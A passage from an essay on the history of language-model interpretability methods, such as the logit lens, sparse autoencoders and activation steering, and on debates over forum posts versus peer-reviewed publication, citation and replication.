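Kao and colleagues also reasoned that if one output layer can decode almost every layer, the layers' states must be similar, so copying a few layers shouldn't disturb the model much. They extended ALBERT-large, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, to 50 layers, and it still reproduced about 80% of the tokens. Making models deeper in this way before fine-tuning raised scores by about 1 point on a question-answering test and 0.6 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it hardly helped on film reviews.

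They found that the early layers of BERT-large were much harder to decode than those of the smaller BERT-base, even though both models have the same residual connections and normalisation. Residual connections therefore can't guarantee readable states, which limits nostalgebraist's explanation of why the logit lens works.

The dates are less clear than the comment suggests. Kao and colleagues posted the paper's first version, *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*, on 25 January 2020, seven months before the blog post. Its abstract is about removing and duplicating layers and doesn't mention decoding intermediate states. The February 2021 version appeared more than five months after the blog post. arXiv lists a paper under its newest title but keeps the date of the first version, so a reader of the listing could easily assume that everything in the paper dated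 from January 2020.

The January version may still have contained the idea. According to its abstract, removing most layers "would not change their outputs". If Kao and colleagues removed the last few layers and kept the output layer, the output layer was reading an intermediate state, which is the later readout. If they removed layers from the middle, the experiment was different, because the remaining layers still processed the state before the output layer read it. They don't specify in the abstract which layers they removed. Only the full January text can settle this, so it remains uncertain who had the idea first and whether nostalgebraist overlooked anything.

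Neither side seems to have known of the other's work. The post doesn't mention the paper, and the paper's February 2021 version doesn't list the post in its references. Citing both, as the commenter proposed, is fair whichever came first.

Aoyama and Schneider (2022) used a similar readout again in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*. They took web reviews containing 55,590 tokens, hid one token at a time, and applied BERT's output layer to the state at that position in every layer. Because the token was hidden, this time BERT's output was a real prediction. In one review, the hidden word was "us". The top prediction was "to" at layer 3 and "him" at layer 6, and became "us" only at layer 11.

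They also calculated where in the network the guesses improved:

expected layer = Σ (ℓ · Δ_ℓ) / Σ Δ_ℓ

Here Δ_ℓ is the accuracy gained at layer ℓ. If accuracy rose by 30 points at layer 2 and by 10 at layer 6, the expected layer would be (60 + 60) / 40 = 3. Aoyama and Schneider got 3.68 for the right part of speech and 5.22 for the exact word. The share of guesses with the right part of speech but the wrong word peaked at about layers 5 and 6 and then fell. nostalgebraist had described much the same order in GPT-2 from a few passages, with words of the right kind appearing before better guesses.

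Aoyama and Schneider cite neither the post nor Kao and colleagues, although their workshop paper was refereed and they thank three anonymous reviewers for their comments.

### The dispute over forum publication

Saphra and Wiegreffe see missed connections of this kind as part of a wider pattern. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing studies of the insides of language models by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in image recognition. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term to distinguish his team's work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when mechanistic interpretability researchers moved to language models in 2021, they didn't engage with the people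 already studying those models and often reinvented their methods. Reading lists in popular guides to the field start with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers may never come across the earlier research.

Overlooking earlier work can do more harm than leaving out a citation. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers showed that many probing methods, without careful experimental design, seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In January 2025, the study of sparse autoencoders on random transformers raised much the same doubt about a newer method. Researchers who knew the probing literature would have had a good reason to compare against random models early, and Bricken and colleagues did run a similar control in 2023.

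Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, criticised the same body of work from inside the AI safety community. He argued in a series of forum posts that its researchers focused on a narrow set of problems and neglected relevant work elsewhere, such as work on turning networks into readable programs. He also objected to hand-picked examples and toy tasks. If a researcher looks at 1,000 neurons and shows only the five clearest, readers learn little about the other 995. The "Love" completion in the activation addition post, chosen as the best of 30, has this weakness, although Turner's team disclosed how they chose it.

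The other complaint against forums is that nobody has to approve a post. An author can leave out baselines or related work, and the post will look no different to a newcomer. Readers may point out the omission, but the author doesn't have to fix it before others build on the result.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, supporters of mechanistic interpretability answered the charge of rediscovery by arguing that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. This responds to the claim that the work was unoriginal, but it doesn't excuse a failure to cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of the argument. They call the approach novel in image recognition, and they credit later work on induction with explaining how pairs of attention heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described single heads.

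Their history is also better evidence about a community than about forums. They sort papers by the authors' networks and backgrounds, so two groups could run the same experiment and only one would count as mechanistic. Both have published on the NLP side of the divide, and they cite some of their own work. Much of the research they discuss appeared in conference papers or web journals, as did several of the works that Casper criticised for cherry-picking examples. Forum publication may have made it easier to ignore older research, but researchers who published in other formats ignored it too.

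Defenders of publishing on forums point first to speed. Sharkey and colleagues posted their interim report nine months before the preprint that built on it, and another researcher had repeated the report's main experiment before the preprint appeared. Under academic conventions, the team might have waited until it had convincing results on a real language model, which it didn't have in 2022.

Researchers can also use forums to share results that would make an awkward paper, such as the negative results on sparse autoencoders that Smith and colleagues posted. If they hadn't shared these, other teams might have spent months finding out the same thing.

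In the comments, readers of the logit lens post corrected nostalgebraist's KL plots and linked the post to Kao and colleagues' paper, a set of related layer visualisations and earlier experiments on models that fill in blanks. These references supplied part of the related-work section that the post lacked. Similarly, Olah and Nanda both commented on Casper's criticism of their work, and Nanda corrected a mistake in Casper's account of one paper.

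Review through comments depends on who comments and whether the author acts on the comments. nostalgebraist revised the post after the comments on KL divergence, but its opening sentence still says that nostalgebraist hadn't seen the observation elsewhere. The post has no note about Kao and colleagues, so a reader who stops before the comments won't learn of the competing claim.

Some LessWrong members have proposed also putting suitable posts on arXiv, where academic search engines would find them and researchers could cite them like any other preprint. If Nanda had done this with his post, he might have kept some of the credit that now goes to Syed and colleagues.

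There are reasonable objections to the proposal. Converting a post takes time its author could spend on research, and many weak posts could make academics less willing to read the good ones. arXiv's recent rule on review articles and position papers would now exclude many of the forum's conceptual essays unless they had first passed peer review elsewhere. The proposal would do more for credit than for quality, because arXiv doesn't referee what it accepts. The proposal makes most sense for posts that report an experiment, like the one on the logit lens.

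The two communities have since grown closer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers have begun to call their own work mechanistic, partly because the label has attracted money and attention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), published in the refereed journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, has authors from both sides, including Casper and Lee Sharkey, who led the interim report on sparse autoencoders, as well as university researchers such as David Bau and Mor Geva.

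### What the formal papers added

For five of the methods, a later paper tested the original post's claim much more rigorously, and not every claim fully held up.

| Post | Later work | Main addition | Effect on the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Belrose and colleagues | More model families, a measure of bias | Narrowed, since the lens fails on some models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues | Real language models, comparison with PCA and random directions | Strengthened |
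| Activation addition | Turner and colleagues, later version | Comparison with competing methods | Weakened |
| Glitch tokens | Land and Bartolo | A detector for many models, a check against training data | Under-training largely confirmed |
| Attribution patching | Kramár and colleagues | Larger models, two causes of missed components | Supported, with a correction |

The most valuable thing formal papers added was usually a comparison that could have shown the method to be weak. Steering had looked impressive beside an unsteered model but did poorly in such a comparison. Sparse autoencoders compared well with PCA, which gave researchers a reason to take them seriously.

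Formal papers also added failure analysis. After Belrose and colleagues' work, a researcher who got gibberish from the logit lens would first suspect a problem with the lens, not the model.

It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from the paper format. Later researchers had better models and could start from the posts' known weaknesses, so they would probably have improved on the originals in any format. Activation addition allows a fairer comparison, because largely the same people wrote the post and the preprint within three months. They replaced most of the selected samples with much larger tests, probably in part because they were writing for academic readers, though they also had three more months to work.

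Blog posts can be careful too. Nanda, Turner's team, and Sharkey and colleagues all included controls or caveats in theirs, although no referee required them to.

Peer review explains less of what the papers added than the table might suggest. The tuned lens tests and the PCA comparison were in preprints, which are public without peer review. Referees often request comparisons and may have asked for those in the later version of the activation addition paper, but the paper's history doesn't show whether they did.

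### What review missed and delayed

Peer reviewers missed problems as well as earlier work. Rimsky and colleagues' paper on averaged steering vectors passed peer review in 2024, the same year that Tan and colleagues showed how unreliable such vectors can be. ICLR accepted work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 on the strength of features that people could understand. Researchers did not thoroughly test whether those features were useful for anything until 2025, and one of the main answers appeared in a forum post.

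Referees don't deserve all the blame for this. They judge the experiments in front of them, and a reviewer in 2023 could hardly have demanded a large comparison with linear probes from the first paper to show that the method worked on real models. But acceptance by a conference means only that a few experts found the evidence adequate at the time, which doesn't guarantee that the method will hold up when other people use it.

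Publication delays mattered less because preprints and posts circulated in the meantime. Geiger and colleagues submitted their article on causal abstraction in January 2023, and a journal published it in 2025. Other researchers were citing and using activation addition long before any conference could have published it. The wait mostly delays official recognition, which matters to academics whose jobs depend on it.

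### Invited commentary in a web journal

Anthropic tried something between a post and a refereed paper when it published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. The company controlled the web journal, as before, but it also published signed comments from outside experts it had invited. Separate responses came from Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory; a team of four who study whether AI systems could be conscious; and Neel Nanda, the only one of the three to specialise in interpretability.

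Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, while the team was still revising the paper. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown "ignition". In their theory, ignition happens in the human brain when a stimulus crosses a threshold and enters awareness suddenly and completely. The Anthropic researchers then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs. The model's early layers represented the ambiguity, but in later layers the concepts the lens finds switched quickly to one interpretation.

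The two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, also thought that the model held too many concepts at once. The estimate was about 25, while human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items. They suspected that several tokens might describe a single idea, and a further analysis found only one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all. They still consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

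They italicized their remarks on the added findings, so readers can tell which results came after the first draft. Ordinary papers rarely mark the experiments that referees asked for. Nanda did more than most referees do and repeated some of the work on an open model. Anthropic published his results although they were mixed.

The commentaries are weakest on independence. Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could stop publication. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the result, which they call "a landmark in consciousness research", because it seems to support their theory. Nanda used to work at Anthropic. Two of the three groups were there mainly to discuss consciousness, so only one person was there to examine the lens as a research tool.

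Even so, an outsider published a partly unsuccessful replication of the Jacobian lens within weeks of its paper. The first known study by outsiders of where the logit lens fails came 31 months after the blog post that introduced it.
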